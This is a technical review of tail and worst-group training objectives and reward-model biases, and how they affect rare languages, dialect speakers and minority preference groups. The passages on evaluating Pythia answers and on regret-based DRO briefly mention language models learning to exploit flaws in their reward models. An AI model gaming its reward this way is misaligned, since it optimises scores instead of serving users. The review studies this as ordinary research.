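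The researchers tested Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters on film reviews, toxic web text and a set of prompts that can elicit harmful answers. They tested the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on the harmfulness prompts. For each prompt they sampled 64 responses and averaged the scores of the worst ones. The table shows Llama's results; higher scores mean less harmful answers. "Pooled method" refers to Chaudhary and colleagues' algorithm.

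| Method | Worst 20% of responses | Worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.70 | −2.26 |
| Original model, with α described in the prompt | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Pooled method, trained at α = 0.9 | 5.68 | 8.86 |
| Pooled method, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.59 | 9.25 |
| Pooled method, separate model for each tested α | 8.63 | 9.42 |
| Blend of two pooled models' outputs | 7.26 | 8.73 |
| One adjustable model | 8.68 | 9.44 |

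The adjustable model is more convenient than separate models for each α, but it did only about as well, since the differences are much smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.2. The two pooled models with fixed α provide better evidence for tail training. Training at α = 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised the score of the worst fifth by 2.9 points and also raised the score of the worst 80%.

On film reviews, with the smallest Pythia model and the pooled method, focusing training more on the tail (α = 0.1 instead of 0.9) raised the score of the worst fifth from 0.29 to 0.66, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered that of the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. The drop is uncertain because the standard deviations are about 0.25.

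When the researchers trained a separate model for each α, their algorithm beat the pooled method in most cases. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* attributes this to the algorithm's learned threshold, which replaces a hard selection of the worst responses. But the test ranked responses within each prompt, as their algorithm does in training and the pooled method does not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of training with the same kind of ranking as the test.

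A model can also learn to exploit the reward model that trains it, so the researchers had another language model, Gemma 4 31B, compare the answers of the smallest Pythia models. On the harmfulness prompts at α = 0.2, Gemma chose the separately trained pooled model's answers over the adjustable model's 56% of the time, although the two models' reward scores were nearly equal (8.58 and 8.54). The researchers did no human evaluation and offer no rule for choosing α.

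This study, too, measured sentiment, toxicity and harmfulness without reporting results by language or user group. Because every prompt keeps its original weight, the method would favour a rare group only indirectly, for instance if the answers that group received varied more in quality than other people's.

### When rare languages score too high

Rewards are estimates, and the lowest ones tend to have the largest downward errors. When the tail is pooled across languages, a small error shared by all responses in one language is enough to change how much training weight that language gets. Suppose 10% of responses are in one language, and true quality follows the same normal distribution in every language. With accurate scores, that language would make up 10% of the worst tenth. Its share falls to 4% if the reward model scores its responses half a standard deviation too high, and rises to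 20% if it scores them half a standard deviation too low.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) measured errors of this kind by giving four reward models the same professionally translated prompts and answers in 23 languages. Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew were among the highest-scoring languages, and English scored lowest. The rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl was −0.81. A pooled tail based on these scores would therefore contain too much English and too little of the languages with less text.

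The differences were large enough to change which answers would enter a tail. With a single cut-off at the median score for all languages, the share of answers above it differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. One reward model scored 23% of the English safety answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones above the cut-off, so a pooled tail with α = 0.5 would include 77% of the English answers and 33% of the Ukrainian ones, although their content was the same. One poor answer, which accepted the premise of a loaded question about free speech and hate speech, scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so it would enter the tail only in English.

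The problem remains when a language model is prompted to act as judge. With GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B as judges, Zhou and colleagues still found gaps of 14 to 33 points, again in favour of languages with less text. Neither judge is among the strongest current models, so the gaps may be smaller with those. The study's lower-resource languages also have far more text than Yoruba or Fijian, and the pattern might not extend to languages that a reward model handles very poorly.

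This error affects a per-prompt tail less. If every response to a Hindi prompt is in Hindi and the reward model adds the same amount to each score, the order of the responses doesn't change, so the tail doesn't either. A per-prompt tail depends instead on whether the reward model correctly ranks answers to the same prompt. The reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested often ranked pairs of such answers correctly more than 90% of the time, even where their average scores differed widely between languages. The usual test of a reward model, its accuracy on pairs of answers, can therefore miss an error that would badly distort a pooled tail.

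But ranking accuracy also varies by language. *mR3* (2025), which develops multilingual reward models, cites evidence that existing ones are less accurate in other languages than in English. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) derives a reward from a model tuned on English preferences. This reward identified the better answer in 71% of English pairs, 69% of French, 67% of German, 62% of Russian and 61% of Spanish. Guessing would give 50%, so a tail of the "worst" Spanish answers chosen by this reward would include many better than those left out. Because all five languages have plenty of text, these figures are weak evidence about rare languages.

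A developer can correct a constant error by subtracting each language's average score. In Zhou and colleagues' data, this kind of correction reduced the gap between languages by 61% on average. But it would also erase a real difference in quality if the developer computed the averages from the model's own responses. If answers in Yoruba really are worse than answers in English, subtracting the averages makes the two look equally good, and Yoruba answers are no longer overrepresented in the pooled tail. The averages have to come from answers of known and equal quality, such as the parallel translations in their study.

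The correction also depends on recognising the language, which is difficult when people mix languages in one message. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English. Many bilingual people routinely mix languages, so they would often get the wrong correction.

### Dialect prompts and dialect answers

Some evidence suggests that reward models score African American English too low. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of answers, each pairing a mainstream English version with a rule-based translation into African American English. All 17 scored the dialect versions lower, by averages of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. A pooled tail based on these scores would contain too many dialect answers because of their wording, even when their content was just as good.

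The result didn't hold for human-written text. On 2,365 pairs of tweets and other informal texts, six reward models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher and two showed no clear difference. The translated answers may have scored badly partly because the rules produced unnatural text. But the human-written texts had no prompt, and reward models expect both a prompt and an answer. The direction of the bias in Yang's reward models also depended on the task. A developer would need to check the particular reward model and task to know whether a pooled tail will contain more dialect speakers or fewer.

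Ranking errors were more consistent. On the translated pairs, all 17 reward models were less accurate in the dialect, by four points on average and seven at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When one prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's phone, the reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored an answer that gave a PIN higher in the dialect. A per-prompt tail would then include the refusal as the bad response, and training would make the language model less likely to refuse, so comparing responses only within a prompt doesn't protect against this kind of error.

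The constant error can also return within a prompt if the model sometimes answers in dialect and sometimes in mainstream English. When Mire and colleagues paired dialect prompts with both kinds of answer, all 17 reward models scored the mainstream answers higher. The dialect answers would fall into the per-prompt tail, and training would make them less probable. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also do this, but a tail objective gives low scores up to 1/α times as much weight.

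Some speakers of African American English may prefer mainstream answers. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which such speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. But the reward models' preference can't be treated as the speakers' own, because the models favored mainstream answers just as uniformly when the prompt was in mainstream English. The same problem arises with languages, where Zhou and colleagues warn that a model could raise its reward by changing the language of its answer, which wouldn't help the person who asked.

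## When the groups are people with different preferences

A reward model can misjudge what a group of users wants, so training on choices that the group's members made themselves is safer. A tail objective can then give extra weight to the group whose choices the model matches worst. But two people may send the same prompt and want different answers, unlike with a mathematics problem, where the right answer is the same for everybody. A model that can't tell the two people apart can't satisfy both.

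### What average training does with a disagreement

For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, direct preference optimisation (DPO) measures how far tuning has moved the model towards the preferred one:

$$h_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before tuning. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta)$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The quantity $\beta h_\theta$ plays the role of a difference between two rewards, so DPO needs no separate reward model, and $\sigma(\beta h_\theta)$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_w$. A small β lets the model move further from its starting point.

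Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, 20% prefer B, and the model doesn't know who is asking. The average loss is lowest when the predicted preference for A is 80%, which gives a loss of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. The model's answers become far more one-sided than people's preferences. With β = 0.1, a predicted preference of 80% multiplies the odds of A over B by $4^{10}$, or about a million, so the minority almost never gets the answer it wants.

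If training instead minimises the higher of the two groups' losses, the predicted preference settles at 50% and both groups have a loss of 0.69. At that point $h_\theta$ is zero, so the model gives A and B in the same proportions as before tuning.

The conflict disappears if the prompt shows which group the person belongs to. The model can then learn to give A to one group and B to the other, and both losses can approach zero.

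### Targeting the worst-served group

Group robust preference optimisation uses this kind of prompt. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, add a description of the person's group to each prompt and apply Group DRO to the DPO loss:

$$\min_\theta\max_g L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta;D_g),$$

where $D_g$ contains the comparisons from group $g$.

Training alternates between the adversary and the model. At each step, the program draws one comparison from the whole dataset, so a group with $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons is drawn with probability $N_g/N$. If the loss on that comparison is ℓ, the program applies the usual Group DRO update to the group's weight $q_g$, with $\ell N/N_g$ in place of the group's mean loss. It then updates the model using the comparison's gradient multiplied by $q_g N/N_g$, where $q_g$ is the new weight.

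The factor $N/N_g$ offsets the size of the group. A group with 10% of the data comes up in one step out of ten, but each appearance counts ten times as much, so on average its weight depends on its loss, not its size. The drawback is that the factor adds noise. For convex losses, Ramesh and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee like the one for Group DRO, but the bound loosens as the smallest group shrinks. Reaching a given bound takes 20 times as many steps when the smallest group has 1% of the data as when it has 20%.

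Ramesh and colleagues first simulated two groups with 300 comparisons in total. When the groups differed only in size, the method did little better than weighting each comparison inversely to the size of its group. It helped more when one group's preferences were harder to learn, a difference that weighting by size can't correct. In some simulations, a version with a squared loss reduced the worst group's loss compared with ordinary training but chose worse actions for that group. They attribute this to overfitting.

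To test this on real opinions, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They used 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. Each prompt named the country. The preferred answer was the country's most popular choice, and the rejected answer was another choice picked at random. They used the squared loss here too, because the DPO loss keeps falling as $h_\theta$ grows and can make a model overconfident. The squared loss pulls $h_\theta$ towards a fixed target instead.

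Averaged over five runs, the group robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst-served country than ordinary training with the same loss function, and it narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served countries. The adversary raised the weights of the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan if the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries. Japan had the most data of the five, while India and China had the least and lost weight, so the worst-served groups were again not the rare ones.

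The test set contained only a tenth of each country's questions, or about 31 for China. If the true accuracy were 70%, a sample of that size would have a standard error of about eight points. Every prompt also named the country, so the model never had to choose between countries. The experiment therefore shows that the method can even out how well a model learns several sets of opinions, but it doesn't test how the method handles conflicts between them.

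Comparing losses across groups can also mislead when members of a group disagree. If 60% of a group's votes on each pair go to the same option, a model given only the group's name cannot get that group's loss below 0.67. For a group with 95% agreement, the minimum is 0.20. The adversary would give the first group more weight even after the model had learned everything it could about that group, which is the problem that baselined loss corrects for topics and languages. The survey experiment avoided this by using only the most popular answer in each country.

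Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that targeting the worst group can reduce average performance. They suggest minimising a mixture of the average loss and the worst-group loss, but leave open how to choose the proportions.

### Several reward models instead of one

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) study reinforcement learning with a reward model in *MaxMin-RLHF* and argue that one reward model can't represent groups with opposed preferences. A reward model fitted to everybody's comparisons predicts the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares of the data, like the 80% in the example above. The language model then learns to satisfy this average, which may not match any group's preferences.

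They prove a lower bound on how much reward a group loses when training uses the common reward model instead of the group's own. The bound is proportional to

$$\epsilon\,(1-\eta),$$

where η is the group's share of the data and ε measures how far its preferences are from those of the other groups. The factor $1-\eta$ is 0.5 for a group with half the data and 0.99 for one with 1%, so it only doubles between these extremes. According to this bound, disagreement matters more than rarity.

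Chakraborty and colleagues call the theorem an impossibility result, but it assumes that the reward model has no information about which group a person belongs to. Their own method also produces a single language model for everybody, so when preferences conflict, it can't close the gap and can only distribute the loss differently.

The method doesn't need group labels, though the developer has to choose the number of groups. It starts with one reward model per group, assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each reward model on its own annotators, and repeats. It then trains the language model on

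$$\max_\pi\min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$ and the last term penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. Each step computes the mean reward of every group and trains on the reward model of the lowest.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators from two groups with different tastes. The clustering assigned every annotator to the correct group after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues then fine-tuned Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's. The table shows, in per cent, the accuracy of a single reward model on one pair of groups and the fine-tuned models' win rates averaged over three pairs. Group B is the minority where the shares are unequal.

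| Training | Reward accuracy, group A | Reward accuracy, group B | Win rate, group A | Win rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 56.3 | 48.2 |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 56.6 | 57.2 |

At a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. With equal groups, it was right about two thirds of the time for each, so much of the failure comes from the imbalance rather than from using only one reward model.

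MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its reward models from equally large groups. If so, the fair comparison is with the first row, where its advantage for group B is 4.3 points. The win rates come from only 50 test prompts, so chance could easily move a single win rate by seven points. In a separate experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF satisfied both groups, but a review can be positive and short, so the two preferences did not really conflict.

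Another difficulty in deciding which group has the lowest reward is that comparisons between answers reveal only differences in reward. If a developer adds 5 to every score from one group's reward model, the model still predicts the same preferences, but the group may no longer appear to be the worst off. The objective as written compares the scores directly, so the group it selects depends partly on each reward model's arbitrary zero point.

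### When the minority supplies few comparisons

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF needs a minority of about 20% before the two groups come close to parity. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and the error bound for a group with $N_u$ comparisons shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N_u}$. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons come from the minority, the minority's error bound is about ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. The language model then trains on a poor estimate of what the minority wants.

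Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, learns from everybody the features of an answer that people care about, such as length or correctness. Each group gets its own weights for combining these features. If an answer is described by $d$ numbers and there are $K$ shared features, a group's reward model is

$$r_u(x,y)=\langle\phi(x,y),\,Bw_u\rangle,$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is the description of the answer, the $d\times K$ matrix $B$ is common to all groups, and the $K$ weights in $w_u$ belong to group $u$. The small group's data have to determine only $K$ numbers instead of $d$.

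Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound for this model that shrinks for every group as the whole dataset grows. Taken literally, the bound would apply even to a group that supplied no comparisons. That can't be right, because no data would determine that group's weights. Sharing features should still help, but it should help a very small group less than the bound implies.

They tested both methods on film reviews, school mathematics problems and single-turn dialogue. The review and mathematics tasks used simulated preferences and known group labels. In the review task, the majority wants short reviews, and the minority wants positive ones but also cares about length. In the mathematics task, the majority wants short solutions, the minority wants detailed step-by-step ones, and both care somewhat about correctness. The table gives the minority's mean score on these two tasks.

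| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

When training used the true scores instead of learned rewards, the minority scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. On reviews, SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF at every minority share, and its score fell less as the minority shrank. On mathematics, it did better at shares up to 10%, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%. One explanation is that shared features help when data are scarce but make it harder to distinguish groups with opposite preferences.

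The mathematics results are too erratic to locate the crossover precisely. MaxMin-RLHF scored worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, and SharedRep-RLHF did slightly worse as the minority grew. The reported margins of error, at most 0.004, are far too small to explain these declines, so they probably leave out the variation between training runs.

A small dataset can also lead the program to target the wrong group. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the number of comparisons needed to identify the worst-off group grows as $1/\Delta^4$, where Δ measures how clearly that group stands apart from the next worst-off. When Δ is half as large, identifying the group takes 16 times as many comparisons.

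### Preference tuning without group labels

A tail objective over single comparisons can reach the same compromise as a worst-group objective without knowing the groups. In the example with an 80% majority, CVaR with α = 0.4 or less also settles at a predicted preference of 50%, because the minority's votes have the highest loss. But it would also settle at 50% if everybody preferred A and 20% of the votes were mistakes.

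*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) compares several methods that make DPO robust to changes in the data. Two of them, KLDPO and WDPO, let an adversary alter the whole distribution of comparisons. KLDPO limits the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the adversary can only reweight comparisons already in the data. WDPO limits it by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data must move to turn one distribution into another, so its adversary can also alter the comparisons themselves.

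Two other methods, rDPO and Dr.DPO, deal with noise. rDPO corrects for labels that annotators flipped at random, and Dr.DPO is designed for noise in single answers and in whole pairs. These methods can work against a minority. If 8% of people sincerely prefer B, correcting for 8% random flips leads to the conclusion that everybody prefers A.

Jian and Yang's own method, TPO, has an adversary with three separate powers, each with its own limit. It can

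- shift weight between groups, up to a set total;
- move each prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, by a small distance while the two answers stay the same;
- flip up to a share ρ of the preference labels.

The third power has a simple effect. If $m=\beta h_\theta$ is the model's margin in favour of the preferred answer, a flipped label raises the DPO loss by exactly $m$. The worst-case loss is therefore

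$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho\max(m,0),$$

which is lowest at $m=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ for ρ below one half. With ρ = 0.05 the best margin is 2.94, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 95%. Ordinary DPO would push the margin up without limit. This restrains the model's confidence in the recorded choice, but it doesn't reveal who might disagree with it.

Group robust preference optimisation uses the first power. Jian and Yang tested each power separately on texts labelled by emotion, with simulated preferences and six groups found by a clustering program. They changed the mix of groups between training and testing and measured the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly in the worst group. These are the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

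| Method | What the adversary may change | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Nothing | 76.2% |
| WDPO | Whole comparisons, within a set distance | 78.9% |
| TPO, groups only | Weights of the groups | 76.8% |
| TPO, prompts only | Embeddings of the prompts | 80.4% |
| TPO, preferences only | Preference labels | 78.0% |
| TPO, all three | All of the above except whole comparisons | 81.7% |

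Reweighting groups gained 0.6 points over DPO, even though this test changed exactly what reweighting is meant to guard against. On Llama-3.2-1B, reweighting made no difference (83.4% with and without it), while WDPO lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.9%. Most of the gain on Qwen came from moving the prompt embeddings, possibly because this makes the model less sensitive to wording. That could help people who phrase things unusually, but the groups here were clusters of similar texts, and the experiment didn't compare dialects or kinds of user.

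TPO doesn't solve the shortage of data either. In Jian and Yang's theorem, the error in the model's parameters shrinks as the fourth root of the number of comparisons in the smallest group, so halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons from that group.

### Regret instead of reward

An adversary can also change the reward scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) uses such an adversary because reward models make mistakes, and a language model trained for long enough learns to exploit them. The usual DRO approach maximises the reward under the worst scores within a permitted distance of the learned ones. The paper instead minimises the worst-case regret, which is the difference between the best achievable reward under the altered scores and the reward the model gets under them.

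Suppose the reward model scores two answers at 1 and 0.8, and the adversary can change the scores by a total of 0.5. The adversary will lower the score of whichever answer the model gives most often, so the model maximises its worst-case reward by giving each answer half the time. The solution is the same if the second answer scores only 0.6, so the reward model's ranking doesn't affect how often the model gives each answer.

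Under a regret objective, lowering an answer's score does less damage, because the best achievable reward may fall too. The adversary does the most damage by raising the score of an answer that the model gives too rarely. The best policy then gives the first answer 70% of the time when the second scores 0.8, and 90% of the time when the second scores 0.6, so it still hedges but also uses the ranking.

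In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the highest score from a held-out reward model during training was 1.43 with the regret objective and 0.79 with the worst-case reward objective. Worst-case reward scored lower than two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that don't guard against the worst case, which reached 1.20 and 1.27.

They target the average preference of all users and don't treat the adversary's choices as groups of people. But the same idea could apply to groups. Suppose two groups give two answers the following rewards.

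| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Group 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Maximising the lowest group reward means always giving B, which raises Group 1's reward by 0.1 but lowers Group 2's by 0.6 compared with always giving A. Minimising the highest regret means giving A about 86% of the time, which keeps each group within 0.09 of its best possible reward.

Another advantage of regret is that it doesn't depend on where each group's reward model puts zero, because a constant added to every score cancels out. It still depends on the scale of the scores. In reward models fitted to comparisons, the scale reflects how consistently members of the group choose, which may differ from how much they care. Regret also ignores how badly off a group is to begin with. Someone who thinks Group 1 has the stronger claim because neither answer serves it well would prefer the first rule.

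### What a country label leaves out

All the worst-group objectives above protect a group's average, so they can leave a minority within the group as badly served as before. The survey experiment by Ramesh and colleagues gave minority views even less weight, because it counted only each country's most popular answer as preferred. Someone in Egypt who disagrees with most Egyptians gains nothing if the model gets better at predicting the majority's answer.

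*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) gives an example from the same survey collection, a question on which 56% of a group held one view and 8% held another. A GPT-2 model tuned with DPO leaned towards the majority view and sometimes gave a neutral answer that wasn't among the recorded views. A method designed to represent the spread of opinion within the group also produced the 8% view. One question isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but it illustrates how a model can have high accuracy for a country without representing the people in it.

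Smaller groups would describe people more precisely but leave fewer comparisons for each group. For example, dividing the 309 questions for China equally among ten regions would leave about 31 per region for training and testing combined. MaxMin-RLHF avoids fixed labels by clustering people according to their choices, but it needs enough choices from each person to assign them to a cluster. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this only with simulated annotators from two distinct groups, but real people may agree on one subject and disagree on another.

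A chatbot also has to know which group a person belongs to when they ask a question. Ramesh and colleagues' prompts stated the country, but most real prompts don't. A developer could infer it from a person's location or dialect, but the guess may be wrong, and even a correct guess about where someone lives may be a poor guide to the answer they want. Asking the person would settle many of these cases without any adversary.

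## Simpler remedies and how to measure a gain for a small group

A developer who knows which training examples come from a rare group can sample that group more often, collect more examples from it, or refit a small part of the finished model on balanced data. None of these methods requires an adversary. A tail objective is worth its extra complexity only if it outperforms them under the same conditions, and making that comparison for a small group takes more test data than many studies have.

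### Balancing the groups

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested seven methods on four datasets. Each method had the same tuning budget of 50 random settings, with five runs of each setting. They balanced groups in two ways. Equal sampling draws every group with the same probability, so the program repeats examples from small groups. Cutting discards examples at random before training until every group is the size of the smallest. A developer without group labels can balance the classes (the possible answers) instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for six of the methods.

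| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Equal sampling of classes | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Cutting groups to equal size | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
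| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Group DRO did best on MultiNLI, by 8.4 points. On the other three datasets, Group DRO and equal sampling of groups both averaged 81.3%, while cutting examples averaged 82.2%. Cutting left 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and still gave the best result there. It lost 1.5 points without early stopping and strong penalties, while the other methods lost between 6.5 and 12. This fits the theorem on reweighting, which doesn't apply to deleted examples.

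Idrissi and colleagues think MultiNLI is different because its shortcut is mild. Only 7% of its examples contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features too. Cutting the groups to equal size would leave 9,126 of 206,175 examples, and losing that much data hurts more than removing the shortcut helps. Group DRO sets its weights according to the losses, so it can balance the groups only partially.

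*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can lower the error on the worst-performing group for maximum-margin classifiers when the features have heavy tails. The larger of two groups then tends to contain more extreme examples, which push the decision boundary towards the smaller group.

*Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) reports that worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training when the rare class was repeated or upweighted, probably because the model overfitted the few minority-group examples in that class. Removing some examples from the large class, then sampling the classes equally, reduced the collapse. Larger pretrained models also had higher worst-group accuracy when the classes were suitably balanced, but scaling up without suitable balancing sometimes lowered it.

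### Training twice

Labelling every training example by group is expensive. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) instead use a first model to find the neglected examples. They train it on the average loss and list the training examples it gets wrong. Its training has to stop early, because a model that fits every example leaves no errors to list. They then train a second model on data in which each listed example appears several times.

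Liu and colleagues afterwards used group labels to check which groups were in the list of errors. On Waterbirds, the worst group, waterbirds on land, made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the list, which included 87.5% of the group. On CivilComments, the worst group made up 0.9% of the training data and 7.8% of the list. On MultiNLI, it made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the list.

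They ran the same check on CVaR, and it is one of the few direct measurements of whether the tail contains the rare group. On Waterbirds, with α = 0.2, the worst group's share of the tail varied between 1% and 10% during training, and at some points the tail included only a fifth of the group. On CelebA, blond men were slightly more concentrated in the tail than in the list of errors, but the best α was 0.0085, so the tail could hold at most 13% of them.

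Just Train Twice seems to work better when its list stays fixed. On the Waterbirds data, a fixed list gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%. Updating the list every ten passes through the data, which makes the method more like CVaR, gave 77.1%. Swapping every example on the list for a random one from the same group made little difference, with accuracy still at 86.0%. The method therefore seems to be an approximate way of balancing groups, in which individual errors matter mainly as clues to group membership.

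Some of the language results come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts between training data and real use that includes CivilComments. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 57.4% with average training, 60.5% with CVaR, 69.3% with Just Train Twice and 69.9% with Group DRO. They add that simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as Group DRO.

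The image results for Just Train Twice depend heavily on the baseline. On CelebA, the original paper reports 47.2% for average training and 81.1% for Just Train Twice. With Idrissi and colleagues' tuning, average training reached 79.7%, and Just Train Twice did slightly worse. The gain on CivilComments remained after the retuning, but sampling the two classes equally matched it.

In a broader comparison, *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also found no method that was best overall. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, and the algorithms helped with some kinds of shift between groups but not others.

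*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. The method uses a 70-million-parameter model to identify hard training examples from how their losses change during training, then trains a larger model on those examples more often. This improved accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, but the study examined hard problems rather than rare users.

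### Refitting the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes retraining only a model's last layer, which takes less compute. The method assumes that ordinary training already teaches the model the features a rare group needs, but that the last layer relies too much on a shortcut. The developer freezes the other layers and refits the last one on a small held-out set, which has equal numbers of examples from every group and is the only data that needs group labels.

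Some variants appeared to work without balanced data, which was puzzling. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, in both the training data and the held-out set. Refitting gave significant gains only when the held-out set was the better balanced of the two. One of the variants weights each held-out example by

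$$e^{-\gamma \hat p_i},$$

up to a factor for its class, where $\hat p_i$ is the probability the first model gave to the right answer. With γ = 2, an example at 10% gets about five times the weight of one at 90%. This is a soft tail objective applied to a single layer, and Hill and colleagues attribute its success to the balance between groups that the weights create.

The assumption about features can fail. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it can help the worst group but is still vulnerable to shortcuts. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trained the features and the classifier on separate parts of the data and reported results that compare well with Group DRO and Just Train Twice.

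These experiments used classifiers. A chatbot's last layer turns internal features into a probability for every possible next token, so refitting that layer could at most correct a preference for the wrong words.

### The newest comparisons on dialects and languages

*Not Safe for All*, which retrained a small text filter for an image generator, makes the comparison closest to the question of rare users. The original filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English. It flagged 32.4% of the same prompts in African American English, 43.8% in Chicano English, and only 8.0% in Jamaican English, so a dialect's rarity alone didn't determine how often its prompts were wrongly flagged.

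The researchers compared three ways of training on imbalanced data. The first used random batches and the average loss. The second kept the average loss but drew equally from 12 groups, one for each combination of six varieties of English and two labels. The third used the same balanced batches with the worst-group loss of Group DRO. Most studies compare only the first and third, so they don't show whether the sampling or the objective made the difference. This experiment separates the two cleanly, although the filter was small and a language model wrote the dialect versions. Most of the improvement came from the balanced batches.

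Fodeh and colleagues didn't include a balanced-sampling baseline, so their study can't settle the same question for larger models. Standard Group DRO improved their 70-billion-parameter model from 79.2 to 80.0 F1 on the main categories, but made the three smaller models worse. A clearer instruction in the training prompts raised the smallest model's score from 66.5 to 77.9, but added only 0.3 points at 70 billion parameters.

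For languages, recent developers mostly adjust how often they sample each one in training. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, made the most errors on low-resource languages when its developers did no upsampling. In *GigaAM Multilingual* (2026), another speech system, sampling languages equally substantially improved results for Kyrgyz, Kazakh and Uzbek and made them slightly worse for English.

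*Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains* (2026) automatically adjusts language sampling during training. With Gemma 2 9B, all but Malay of the five languages it favoured most were low-resource. With the older XLM-R Large, the top five included better-documented languages such as Hebrew. Whether adaptive sampling favours rare languages therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

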